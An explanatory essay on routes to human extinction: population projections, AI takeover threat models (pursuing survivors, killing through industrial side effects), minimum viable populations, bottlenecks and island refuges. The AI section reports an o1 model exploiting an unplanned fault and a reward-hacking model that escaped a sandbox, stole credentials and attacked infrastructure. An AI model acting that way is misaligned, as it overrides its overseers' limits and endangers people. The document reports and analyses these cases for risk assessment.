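Swanson and Tayman project what would happen if all births stopped in 2024. The population would fall from 8.1 billion to 4.5 billion in 2064 and 484 million in 2104, and the last people would die in 2134. Swanson and Tayman also say that humanity would be "effectively gone" by 2089, when nobody under 65 would be left to look after the rest. But they do not model that collapse, and their figures imply that well over a billion people would still be alive then.

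In their other projection fertility keeps falling. They measure it by the number of children under five for each adult aged 15 to 44, which fell by 7.5 per cent between 2019 and 2024, to 0.183. They assume the same percentage fall every five years from then on, so after n five-year steps the ratio is:

0.183 × 0.925ⁿ

| Year | World population if fertility keeps falling |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.1 billion |
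| 2074 | 7.6 billion |
| 2124 | 2.8 billion |
| 2174 | 363 million |
| 2224 | 17 million |
| 2274 | 273,000 |
| 2324 | 1,700 |
| 2394 | 0 |

Swanson and Tayman think humans could go extinct around 2359 if the economy and health services collapsed, but again they do not model this scenario. When they start from United Nations data, the date moves to 2430.

Even this slow decline depends on an extreme assumption. If births per woman fell at the same rate from about 2.3 today, women would have an average of 0.15 children by 2200. If fertility instead settled at 1.5 children per woman, each generation would be about 71 per cent as large as the one before. With 30 years to a generation, the population would take about 1,200 years to fall from 8.3 billion to 8,300.

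Swanson and Tayman also say that asteroids, plagues and wars would leave small, scattered groups that would die out too, only sooner. This is the claim of delayed extinction, but their projections do not test it because they model a single world population with declining births, not separate groups of survivors.

Still, the no-births projection describes the one demographic route to extinction that living far apart does not block. After a famine or an epidemic, a single healthy group can grow and resettle the places where others died. If nobody anywhere can have children, no group can do this, and people on a remote island grow old and die out just as people in a city do.

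The loss has to be universal, though. If one community of a million people grew by 1 per cent a year from 2024, it would number more than 30 million by 2374, when the projection has four people left in the world. Falling birth rates that come from people's choices therefore seem unlikely to end the species as long as some groups choose differently and pass that choice on.

To cause extinction, a physical cause of infertility would have to reach every group, as any other hazard would. Swanson and Tayman cite research showing that sperm counts are falling worldwide, but they think an end to births in our lifetimes is unlikely. If births did end, the youngest women would still be of childbearing age some forty years later, so a working civilisation would have time to look for a remedy, but a few survivors without laboratories would probably have no way to look for one.

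### Evidence that would help to decide

Rodriguez could be right about the first few decades even if the survivors died out centuries later, so evidence about the immediate aftermath cannot settle the dispute. A systematic record of small communities that lost contact with the outside world would be more useful, especially if it included their sizes, how long they lasted and what ended them. Delayed extinction would look unlikely if communities of a few thousand nearly always lasted for centuries. If they often died out, we would also need to know whether distant communities tended to fail at the same time.

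Historians could also compare how quickly populations grew back after one disaster and after two in close succession. Slow growth after one disaster would mean that survivors stay in danger longer, and little or no growth after a second would support the idea that shocks compound.

Researchers could test part of the double catastrophe now by growing crops without fuel or bought fertiliser, using whatever seed is in local stores, under conditions that change as fast as the climate models predict. If most regions still produced enough food, rapid warming would be much less likely to kill off the survivors. Harvest failures in nearly all regions within the same few years would be evidence for the kind of shared danger that Rodriguez finds hard to imagine.

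## The view that a misaligned AI is the exception

Rodriguez's case for survival depends on people living far apart and facing different dangers. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain why they think this would not save anyone from a misaligned AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns against building superintelligence, or AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task.

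Critics of this view mostly accept that a takeover by a misaligned AI would be a disaster, but they disagree about what the AI would do with people once it held nearly all power. Whether any AI could gain that much power is a separate question.

### The argument from pursuit

When an agent searches for survivors, finding one group can endanger others that have no contact with it. If the agent finds one group by the heat of its fires, it can look for the same sign everywhere else, so a hiding method that fails once may soon fail in many places. Differences between groups also give less protection, because the agent could use one method against islanders and another against desert herders.

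An AI in control of the planet would also have no deadline. People with enough stored food can outlast ten years of cold, but they cannot count on outlasting a searcher that never has to stop. Better hiding would only delay discovery. If each of the 100 hunted groups in the earlier example had a 99 per cent chance of escaping in any one year, instead of 90 per cent, the chance that the AI had found all of them after t years would be:

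(1 − 0.99ᵗ)¹⁰⁰

If the AI never gets better at searching, this is under 1 per cent after 300 years and over 99 per cent after 1,000.

*The problem* (2025), MIRI's introduction to AI as an extinction threat, explains why MIRI expects such persistence. To succeed at long and complex tasks, an AI must be both able and disposed to anticipate obstacles and change its plans. MIRI therefore expects smarter-than-human AIs to "stubbornly reorient towards particular targets". *The problem with advanced AI* (2025) quotes this passage.

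Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which has no emotions but still defends every pawn because a thorough search for winning moves produces that behavior. He also describes a test in which OpenAI asked its o1 model to break into a piece of software that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found a second fault, used it to start the software, and had the software print the answer.

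Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) describes a more recent example, an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model in a setting where it could exploit weaknesses in its reward system. In later tests, the model broke out of a simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure while trying to finish its task. Both cases are good evidence that AI systems can persist at a task in ways their makers did not plan. But hunting people would also require a reason, so neither case is evidence that an AI would do it.

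Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, suggests that a superintelligence might kill everyone because the people who built it could build another, which might threaten the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from doing so.

Soares's argument gives an AI a much better reason to destroy laboratories and chip factories than to hunt down the last survivors. A few thousand herders could not build a superintelligence for centuries, if ever, so the threat he describes would mostly be gone long before the last people were killed. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in a reply to Soares that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make itself safe from humanity with less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter says that several AI guards per person would take few resources compared with keeping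 the people alive.

If guarding the survivors would take almost none of an AI's resources, killing them might take almost none either. A very slight preference could then decide whether the AI killed them, and the argument from pursuit does not show which preference it would have.

### Extinction as a side effect

An AI could also end humanity without searching for survivors. Soares quotes Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Living things store energy, and Soares argues that an AI indifferent to people would collect it whenever doing so yielded more energy than it used. He adds that even if the AI had no use for human bodies, the Earth would freeze if it surrounded the Sun with machines to capture the light.

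In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (autumn 2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation, lists several ways the damage could start on Earth. Rapid industrial growth might boil the oceans, use up the living world for energy and materials, or take the whole planet apart. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* (2026), an AFP report, that a future AI might remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. He doubts that people could predict its methods, just as chimpanzees could not list all the ways humans might wipe them out.

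For the last survivors, a misaligned AI that makes the atmosphere unlivable is a more serious threat than one that hunts them down. The AI needs no motive to kill them, and remoteness doesn't protect them, because islanders and submarine crews need the same atmosphere as everyone else. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single change can kill every surviving group, and unlike the darkness after an asteroid impact, it could be permanent.

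Yudkowsky argues that we can't count on AIs to stop growing once they have enough. A company whose AI settled in the woods with a solar panel would call it a failure and build another, he says, and training AIs on harder and harder problems makes them less likely to stop. This is plausible for some AIs. But an AI that kept expanding might still leave people somewhere to live, and Yudkowsky and Soares need a further argument to show that it would not.

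### The case in the book, and the warnings of September 2026

The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a critical review, finds three explicit premises in the book: that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, that it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and that every existing plan for preventing this will fail. According to the review, the book also assumes, with hardly any argument, that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals and the power to pursue them. If someone could build one that only answered questions honestly, the side effect might never arise.

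On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say the most likely result of rushing to build smarter-than-human AI is that it consumes the Earth for resources. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call this "overwhelmingly more likely" than survival. They do not claim certainty. They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, even though a brilliant doctor might save him.

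MIRI is more precise in its 2025 introduction, where its research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond soon and aggressively. This figure includes the chance that an AI takes over at all, so if extinction would come only after a takeover, they must think a takeover would kill everyone at least 90% of the time.

The subject reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded on X that he and others there earnestly believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at ">10% within the next decade", according to Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* (2026). He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and he rated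 the risk from existing models as low. Financial Express notes that the estimate was his own, not Anthropic's.

The same month, Soares said in a CNN report carried by Scripps News that the danger was "literally everyone on the planet dying, like the last human drawing the last breath", and called this the most likely outcome. He also repeated the argument from side effects. He expected escaped AIs to make the Earth uninhabitable for people if they had any goal that more computers would serve and no reason to keep it habitable.

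Hubinger's 10 per cent is much lower than MIRI's 90, but he may not disagree with MIRI about how likely a takeover is to leave survivors. His figure covers only ten years and accounts for the chance that no takeover happens. If a takeover killed everyone 90 per cent of the time, a 10 per cent chance of extinction would require about an 11 per cent chance of takeover within the decade. If a takeover killed everyone only a quarter of the time, the same chance of extinction would require a 40 per cent chance of takeover. He does not say in his post which he had in mind.

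Some critics reject such percentages altogether. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls them "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's report. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told CNN that scientific claims must be open to disproof. They are right that there is no record of AI takeovers from which to calculate a frequency. The percentages summarise people's judgement, and they are useful mainly for showing where people disagree.

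### Whether an AI would spare people

Christiano's reply to Soares gives much of the opposing case. He guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it could eventually obtain. Keeping the Earth livable might delay its expansion by about a month. People would readily give up a trillionth of their resources, which is about 100 dollars a year for all of humanity combined, for many causes they care little about. He sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would not do the same for the species that built it.

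He still puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50 per cent. He thinks the most likely cause of humanity's death after a takeover is conflict between AIs, because an AI that expanded a few days faster than its rivals could end up with a much larger share of everything. A weak AI might also kill many people because it had no safer way to stop them resisting.

Following this reasoning, Greenblatt estimates that a takeover, in which misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, would carry about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction within 300 years. He also estimates that it would kill about half of the people now alive, on average. He considers three causes of these deaths.

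| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25 per cent chance that a high fraction die | 15 per cent |
| The takeover itself | About 25 per cent of people on average | 5 per cent |
| A motive to kill people or alter them drastically | 8 per cent chance that many die | 4 per cent |

His figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion has not already killed everyone.

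For industrial expansion, he starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive. He thinks there is about a 20 per cent chance that a small motive would not be enough. The AI might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, several AIs might be racing one another, or saving people might be such a low priority that the AI never got round to it. This leaves roughly a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough:

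0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

He adds a little for the chance that the AI cares a lot about people, and a little more for the chance that it does not want to expand quickly. He ends with a 25 per cent chance that a high fraction of people die and a 15 per cent chance that everyone does.

Greenblatt does not explain the difference between 25 and 15 per cent, which concerns the last survivors. His numbers imply a 60 per cent chance that industrial expansion kills everyone else once it has killed a high fraction of people. He had been more explicit in a comment on Soares's 2023 post, where he gave a takeover a 50 per cent chance of killing more than 99 per cent of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance of killing everyone. He later lowered the 50 per cent to about 20. Rodriguez, by contrast, calls extinction "fairly unlikely" even after a war that kills 99.99 per cent of people. So Greenblatt, a leading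 critic of Yudkowsky and Soares on this point, also treats AI as very different from other hazards.

The fighting during a takeover is more like an ordinary catastrophe. He expects it to kill 25% of humanity on average, but extinction accounts for only 5 of those 25 percentage points. An AI trying to win power has little to gain from killing people who cannot resist it.

### Objections to a small motive

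Yudkowsky denies that an AI would spare people just because doing so would take few of its resources. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. He says that asking an AI to let that light through is like asking Bernard Arnault, who has 170 billion dollars, for 77 of them. Arnault can easily afford it but has no reason to pay. He also argues that people couldn't trade for the light, because an AI could put it to better use than they could.

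Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did care about people, the size of the Solar System would hardly matter. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 billion watts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Greenblatt agrees. Both also think that an AI with no reason to keep people alive would end up killing them, so they disagree about how likely an AI is to have such a reason.

Greenblatt suggests two reasons a misaligned AI might spare people. It might pick up some concern for them in training, or somebody else might offer it something in return for sparing them. These trading partners could be aliens it meets later, or beings it never communicates with. Philosophers call the latter case acausal trade, where each side acts on a prediction of what the other would do. The second reason is very hard to assess, since nobody knows whether such trading partners exist or what they would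 want.

A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* disputes that an AI that cared slightly about people would leave them a small share of its resources. Someone who values a peach at 5 dollars and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, not one apple for every hundred peaches. Similarly, an AI that slightly liked having people around might always find a better use for the Earth. Greenblatt answers that he means an AI that cares enough to give up a billionth of its wealth, even after learning how much that could buy. People often care in this way. He thinks most would not kill a planet of aliens for its resources if leaving them alone meant giving up so little. Another commenter says that this generalises from a single example, since other kinds of mind may not share human values.

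Soares goes further in his 2023 post, saying that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, he and Yudkowsky add that larger preferences would distort a small one. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they note that people who want to preserve nature might still remove its cruellest parasites, and that an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might edit people to suit itself. This is a strong argument that people would not get a good future, but a weaker one that nobody would survive, because some of the edited people would still be living human beings.

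After more discussion, Greenblatt became somewhat less optimistic. He put the chance that AIs would themselves care enough to keep people alive at 35 per cent. He gave a 75 per cent chance that trade would give them enough reason to do so, provided they cared about such trades and nobody offered them more for something else. He raised the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to 35 per cent, but kept his estimate for something like extinction at about 25 per cent.

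| Source | Outcome | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, on Soares's 2023 post | Billions die | An AI takeover | About 50 per cent |
| Greenblatt, on the same post | Everyone dies | An AI takeover | About 33 per cent, later lowered |
| MIRI's research leaders, 2025 | Extinction | No aggressive policy response soon | Over 90 per cent |
| Greenblatt, autumn 2025 | Extinction within 300 years | An AI takeover | About 25 per cent |
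| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | None stated | Over 10 per cent |

None of these people has claimed to have studied closely whether an AI would leave survivors. Greenblatt calls his post "pretty low-effort notes", and Soares confirmed in 2023 that he did not think much about whether an AI might spare people. They disagree because they make different guesses about the preferences of a system that nobody has built. Better evidence on how training shapes an AI's preferences might help, although Yudkowsky and Soares warn that kind behaviour in training is weak evidence of what an AI would do with far more power.

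### People an AI keeps alive

Greenblatt notes that an AI could boil the oceans and still keep people alive in a shelter. Humanity would not be extinct, however few people survived. But if they could never regain control of their future, the outcome would be an existential catastrophe, like the permanent oppressive regime that Greaves describes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such a life to living in a terrarium and would consider it a tragedy on a cosmic scale even if the people inside were happy.

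The estimates above differ in how they treat some outcomes that are harder to classify. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI changes them against their will into very different people, so his 25 per cent may include some outcomes in which humans are still alive. He counts people as alive if they agree to have their minds copied into computers, even though this might leave no living *Homo sapiens*. His 2023 figure excludes cases where the AI lets everyone live a normal lifespan but does not let human civilisation continue. If births stopped in such a case, humans would be extinct within about a century even if the AI killed no one.

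Soares and Greenblatt disagree partly about what counts as survival. Soares thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he would still say that it had killed people if it replaced them with an improved copy. He also allowed that humanity might get a small future in an alien zoo, and did not argue against this with high confidence.

People in a terrarium would also depend entirely on the AI that kept them. If it changed its mind, lost a war with another AI or made a serious mistake, they could all die at once, and they could do nothing to prepare. Their surviving for 300 years would be weak evidence that they would survive for 10,000.

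Greenblatt thinks people should act much the same now whether a takeover has a 10 or a 90 per cent chance of causing extinction, because humanity would lose control of its future either way. A commenter on Soares's post replies that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. The difference also matters to anyone who counts only extinction, because lowering that chance from 90 to 25 per cent removes nearly three-quarters of the extinction risk from a takeover.

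## How few people are enough to continue the species

Estimates of how many people could continue the species range from about a hundred to more than 40,000. Much of the gap arises because researchers set different requirements, such as how long the group has to last and how certain its survival has to be.

A minimum viable population is the smallest population with a stated chance of lasting a stated time. In 1981 the ecologist Mark Shaffer proposed a 99 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, for an isolated population exposed to chance births and deaths, environmental change, genetic problems and natural catastrophes. *Minimum viable populations*, a 2011 review by Flather, Hayward and colleagues, notes that Shaffer chose both numbers "tentatively and arbitrarily". Researchers after Shaffer have more often used a 95 per cent chance of lasting 50 to 100 years.

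### Bad luck and disasters

Bad luck with births is a serious danger only to very small groups, and the danger is smaller if the group tends to grow. If each person in the earlier simplified model left 1.1 surviving children on average instead of one, ten founders would have about a 14 per cent chance of dying out this way, and fifty would have about a 1 in 16,000 chance.

The chance of extinction never falls to zero. In *Extinction in population dynamics*, Escudero, Buceta and colleagues modelled organisms that live in a refuge and die if they leave it. The standard equations treat the population as a continuous quantity and give a critical refuge size above which survival is certain. When the researchers counted individuals instead, no finite refuge guaranteed survival, although a large one could make extinction unlikely if competition inside was weak. Their organisms reproduce by splitting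 in two, so the model does not give a minimum population for humans.

Extra people also give no protection against a disaster that kills everyone in one place. If such a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of striking each year, a group living there has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, whether it has 500 members or 50,000, so it fails Shaffer's standard at any size. The group would meet the standard only if the yearly chance were below about 1 in 100,000. For a 95 per cent chance of lasting a century, the yearly chance could be as high as 1 in 2,000.

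### Inbreeding and effective size

Geneticists measure a population by its effective size, Ne. This is the size of an idealised breeding population that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one. If the effective size stays constant, the average level of inbreeding after t generations is:

F = 1 − (1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

F is the chance that a person's two copies of a gene descend from the same copy in the founding group. In each generation, two copies picked at random have a 1 in 2Ne chance of coming from the same parental copy, and the formula compounds that chance over t generations.

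| Effective size | F after 10 generations | F after 40 generations (about 1,000 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 per cent | 87 per cent |
| 50 | 10 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 500 | 1 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 5,000 | 0.1 per cent | 0.4 per cent |

*Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018), a study of interstellar travel, gives the inbreeding coefficient, F, as 6.25 per cent for a child of first cousins and 25 per cent for a child of a brother and sister. It takes 5 per cent as the level at which harm begins. A population with an effective size of 50 passes that level in the sixth generation, while one of 500 takes about fifty generations.

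The figures in the table are for a group that never grows. If a group with an effective size of 50 grew by 1 per cent a year, and its effective size grew at the same rate, F would level off at about 4.5 per cent. A group that is small for only a few generations is therefore in much less danger than one that stays small.

An article in The Conversation, a site where academics write for general readers, explains the 50/500 rule that conservationists often use. An effective population size of 50 should prevent inbreeding from damaging health and fertility, and one of 500 should preserve enough genetic diversity for the population to adapt to later changes. The article warns that the figure of 50 is based largely on laboratory animals, and that 100 may be more accurate in the wild.

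The number of people has to be larger than the effective size because some are too young or too old to have children, and others have none or have unusually large families. An uneven number of men and women also matters. With Nm breeding men and Nf breeding women, the effective size is at most about:

4 × Nm × Nf / (Nm + Nf)

Ten men and ninety women have an effective population size of only 36. The Conversation gives an average across species of one effective individual for every five to ten members of a population, though the ratio varies. At that average, an effective size of 50 requires 250 to 500 people, and one of 500 requires 2,500 to 5,000.

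These numbers are goals for keeping a population genetically diverse. Flather and colleagues point out that these goals have little direct connection with the risk of extinction. A group that falls below them may have more sick children and adapt less well but still survive.

### The conservation figure of 5,000

Some conservationists wanted a single minimum population size for all species. Traill and colleagues, whose work Flather and colleagues review, argued that a population needs at least 5,000 adults. Earlier analyses had estimated the size a population needs for a 99 per cent chance of lasting 40 generations. One found an average of 7,316 for 102 vertebrate species, another found a median of 1,181 for 1,198 populations of animals and plants, and a third found a median of 4,169 for 212 species.

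Flather and colleagues object that estimates vary widely around these averages. Those for the grizzly bear run from 395 to 44,259, and those for the mountain gorilla from 630 to 11,919, even after adjustments meant to make them comparable. Much of the evidence is also thin, because biologists had studied half of the 102 vertebrate populations for less than two generations, and the analysis extrapolated from those records to forty generations. When Flather and colleagues allowed for part of the uncertainty in that extrapolation, 5,000 fell outside the plausible range for 60 per cent of the species.

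The choice of populations matters too. The second analysis included many that were already shrinking, often because of hunting or lost habitat. Restricting it to relatively stable ones lowered the median from 1,181 to 355. The lower figure is a better guide for human survivors only if the effects of the original catastrophe are no longer killing them.

Flather and colleagues reject a universal minimum population size, but they still suspect that long-term survival usually takes several populations totalling thousands of individuals. The passenger pigeon died out after numbering 3 to 5 billion, while the Puerto Rican parrot was increasing with at most about a hundred mature birds. Some forecasters use a fall below 5,000 people as a stand-in for extinction, but there is no biological reason to expect 4,900 people to die out and 5,100 to survive.

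### Crews for starships and Mars

Studies of space settlement deal with humans directly, though under unusual conditions. The anthropologist Cameron Smith gives the most cautious estimate. In *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014), he considers a five-generation voyage of about 150 years and concludes that 14,000 to 44,000 people could complete it in good health. He recommends 40,000, including 23,400 of reproductive age.

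Inbreeding alone cannot explain so large a number. With an effective size of 500, the formula gives an F of only 0.5 per cent after five generations. Smith also wants to preserve diversity and allows for at least one severe catastrophe on the way. Bare survival would take far fewer people, he says in Live Science's *What's the minimum number of people needed to survive an apocalypse?*: "With populations in the low hundreds, you can probably survive for many centuries." But he compares planning for the bare minimum to flying to New York with just enough fuel to reach the runway.

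Marin and Beluffi simulated a 6,300-year voyage on a ship with room for 500 people, running it 100 times for each starting crew size. A starting crew of 50 succeeded about half the time, and a crew of 98 succeeded every time. The founders were unrelated, women had children only between the ages of 32 and 40, and couples stopped having children whenever the ship was 90 per cent full. A disaster killed 30 per cent of the crew in year 2500, but by then the ship was full and the survivors always recovered.

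The figure of 98 depends on Marin and Beluffi's ban on children between relatives, so it is not a biological minimum. Voyages failed when nobody could find a permitted partner, but when they allowed an inbreeding coefficient (F) of up to 10 per cent, a crew of 60 arrived without trouble. The simulation leaves out mutation, selection and genetic drift, and they say the number might rise once these are included. The ban can't have covered every shared ancestor, because someone with no inbreeding anywhere in their family tree has 128 different ancestors seven generations back, and the ship set out with 98 people.

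Their most useful result for survivors on Earth is that when births are too few to replace the people who die, starting with more people only delays extinction. When they fixed the average at two children per woman, a crew of 150 died out about a tenth of the way through the voyage, and a crew of 14,000 died out around year 1300.

Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, calculates the minimum from hours of work rather than genetics. Settlers on Mars would have to produce air, energy, metal and buildings, grow food and raise children. He assumes that about 31 per cent of their total time is available for this work. People can share a habitat or a water system, so the work per person falls as the group grows. To account for this, Salotti divides the hours a lone settler would need for each task by a sharing factor, n^α, where n is the number of settlers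 and α depends on the task. He estimates that 110 settlers would have enough time to do all the work.

He calls this a rough estimate, and it depends heavily on α. Suppose a lone settler would need ten times the hours available. If α were 0.5 for every task, the minimum would be 100 people, but at 0.4 it would be 316.

| Estimate | People | Period | What determines the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | 6,300 years | Finding partners who are not relatives |
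| Salotti | 110 | None stated | Having enough hours to do the work on Mars |
| The Conversation, to avoid inbreeding | 250 to 500 | None stated | An effective size of 50 |
| The Conversation, to keep adapting | 2,500 to 5,000 | None stated | An effective size of 500 |
| Traill and colleagues | 5,000 adults | Long term | Averages across many species |
| Smith | 14,000 to 44,000 | About 150 years | Good health despite a severe catastrophe |

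Given the lower figures, Rodriguez's claim that about 300 people could rebuild the species is plausible, as long as they can find food and have enough children. The higher figures are a better guide to how many people a planner should want.

### Populations that started small

Some real populations began with very few people. Dartnell cites an analysis of mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers, suggesting that the first Maori settlers of New Zealand included about 70 breeding women. That implies a little over 140 people in all. He says a similar analysis gives a comparable number of founders for most Native Americans.

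Ashkenazi Jews descend largely from a medieval population that geneticists estimate numbered in the hundreds. They now number in the millions, but have higher than average rates of some inherited disorders, such as Tay-Sachs disease. On Pingelap, a Pacific atoll, a typhoon in the late eighteenth century left about twenty survivors. Their descendants still live there, and an unusually large share of them are completely colour-blind.

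A population can also survive for thousands of years with low genetic diversity. *Northwest African Neolithic initiated by migrants from Iberia and Levant* describes ancient people in north-west Africa who went through a severe bottleneck, or sharp fall in numbers. Their genetic make-up then stayed much the same for at least 7,000 years, with no substantial mixing with people from across the Mediterranean.

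These cases are good evidence that a few hundred people can be enough, and that inbreeding can cause disease without causing extinction. But they are poor evidence of how often such groups succeed, because groups that died out left no descendants for geneticists to study. If 100 groups of 150 people had set out and 90 had died out, living people would carry DNA from only the ten that survived. Polynesians also settled Pitcairn and Henderson islands, but nobody lived on either when Europeans arrived, and it is unclear whether the last inhabitants died or left.

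A founding population may also have been larger than it needed to be, so its size does not show that a smaller group would have failed. The Conversation reports preliminary work suggesting an effective size of about 250 for the first Aboriginal Australians, and infers that at least several thousand people arrived, although its own ratio of total to effective population would give 1,250 to 2,500.

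### Ancient bottlenecks

A much older population might provide stronger evidence. Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, used the genomes of 3,154 living people to estimate the size of past populations. They concluded that the population of our ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals some 930,000 years ago and stayed near that level for about 117,000 years.

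If that were right, a small population would have lasted far longer than any of the estimates above require. With generations of 24 years, the inbreeding formula gives an F of about 85 per cent over the period, ignoring new mutations. But if one in every five to ten people was a breeding individual, the total population would have been 6,400 to 12,800, well above 1,280.

Other geneticists doubt that the bottleneck happened. Hu and colleagues used a method called FitCoal, which infers past population sizes from how many genetic variants are rare and how many are common. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, constructed a history with only a mild decline that produces nearly the same pattern of variants. They simulated genomes from that history and analysed them with three methods. Two recovered roughly the right history, but the third,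 FitCoal, inferred a sharp bottleneck that the simulated history did not contain.

Deng and colleagues also note that Hu and colleagues found the signal in African populations but not in others. Those populations separated long after the supposed bottleneck, so all of them should show signs of it. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found that a model with the bottleneck fits the data worse than one without it. The developers of FitCoal have replied that their method reliably recovers the bottleneck in simulations, while the software their critics used to construct the alternative history does not detect it.

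Fossils do not settle the matter. In *Did our ancestors nearly die out?*, a commentary in *Science*, Ashton and Stringer note that fossils from this period are sparse and that it is too old to study with ancient DNA. They think humans were probably widespread inside and outside Africa at the time. In a passage quoted in Popular Archaeology's *Genomic model suggests population decline in human ancestors*, they infer that whatever caused the bottleneck had limited or brief effects on other human populations.

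The assumption of a single ancestral population may be wrong. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, found that two ancestral populations explain modern genomes better than one. In their model, the populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and mixed again about 300,000 years ago. The population that contributed more to our ancestry went through a strong bottleneck just after the split, but its size then doesn't give the total number of humans alive, because the other population existed at the same time.

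The best-known supposed bottleneck followed the eruption of Toba, a volcano in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. A popular hypothesis holds that the resulting cold reduced humanity to a few thousand people. But archaeologists have since found similar stone tools below and above the ash in India, and signs that people on the South African coast lived there throughout the period. Another explanation for the low genetic diversity of people outside Africa is that small groups left Africa and founded the populations elsewhere. An earlier proposed bottleneck, between 190,000 and 130,000 years ago, also lacks clear genetic evidence, according to *The First Modern Human Dispersals across Africa*.

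The evidence for ancient bottlenecks is too uncertain to show that a thousand or so people are enough to continue the species, or that humanity has already come close to extinction.

### Keeping skills and finding one another

A group large enough to avoid inbreeding may be too small to keep its skills. Suppose one adult in 1,000 can smelt iron, and the survivors are a random sample. A group of 100 adults has about a 90 per cent chance of including nobody who can smelt iron. For a group of 5,000 adults, the chance is under 1 per cent. But if that larger group needed fifty equally rare crafts, it would have about a 29 per cent chance of lacking at least one.

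Salotti lists the loss of know-how among the risks to a small settlement. On Mars, everyone could die within days if nobody knew how to repair the air supply. On Earth, the skills that matter most are finding food and water, making shelter and caring for children. Far more people have those skills, although the skills needed differ from place to place.

Dartnell thinks a few hundred people in one place would have enough genetic variety to repopulate the world, but would probably be too few to keep farming reliably. They might have to live by hunting and gathering, which supports only sparse populations and is hard to leave behind. He calculates that even if their numbers grew by 2 per cent a year, the fastest the world's population has ever grown, they would need eight centuries to match the population at the time of the Industrial Revolution. Losing farming would probably make recovery even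 slower, though it would not by itself end the species.

The survivors also have to be able to reach one another, because isolated bands of ten would at best fall in the first row of the inbreeding table. The survivors would not all need to live together, though. According to Smith, early farming villages had between a few hundred and about 1,000 people, and he suspects that they exchanged marriage partners.

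Spreading out also protects against local disasters, as Rodriguez argues. Suppose every valley has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills everyone in it. If all 5,000 people live in one valley, they have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years. If they live in ten valleys of 500, and the disasters are independent, the chance that at least one valley escapes disaster for that long is about 99 per cent, even if nobody resettles the empty ones. At The Conversation's ratio, each valley would have an effective size of only 50 to 100, so its people would need to find some partners elsewhere.

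## Islands, shelters, submarines and other places of refuge

If a few hundred or a few thousand people are enough to continue the species, one refuge could save it. A refuge is a place, natural or built, where a group could outlast a catastrophe and then sustain itself. Many places would keep people alive for a few months, but far fewer would let them feed themselves and raise children after their stores ran out.

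### Island states

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, scored 20 island states that have more than 250,000 people and no land borders. Each was scored from 0 to 1 on its location, population, resources and society. Australia came first with 0.71, followed by New Zealand with 0.68 and Iceland with 0.64, according to ScienceAlert. Boyd and Wilson's second study, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021), used 14 measures, including education, military strength and health security. The top three kept their order, though New Zealand fell to 0.64 and Iceland to 0.58. Japan and Cuba came next, according to Newswise.

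These scores rate a country's chances of keeping a modern society going, which is much harder than keeping some people alive. Global Voices' *Is the Caribbean apocalypse-proof?* (2020) reports that Wilson wanted a "technologically-adept population" that could resettle the Earth. He left smaller islands out of the ranking, although he thought they might well survive without help. A ranking concerned only with extinction should include them.

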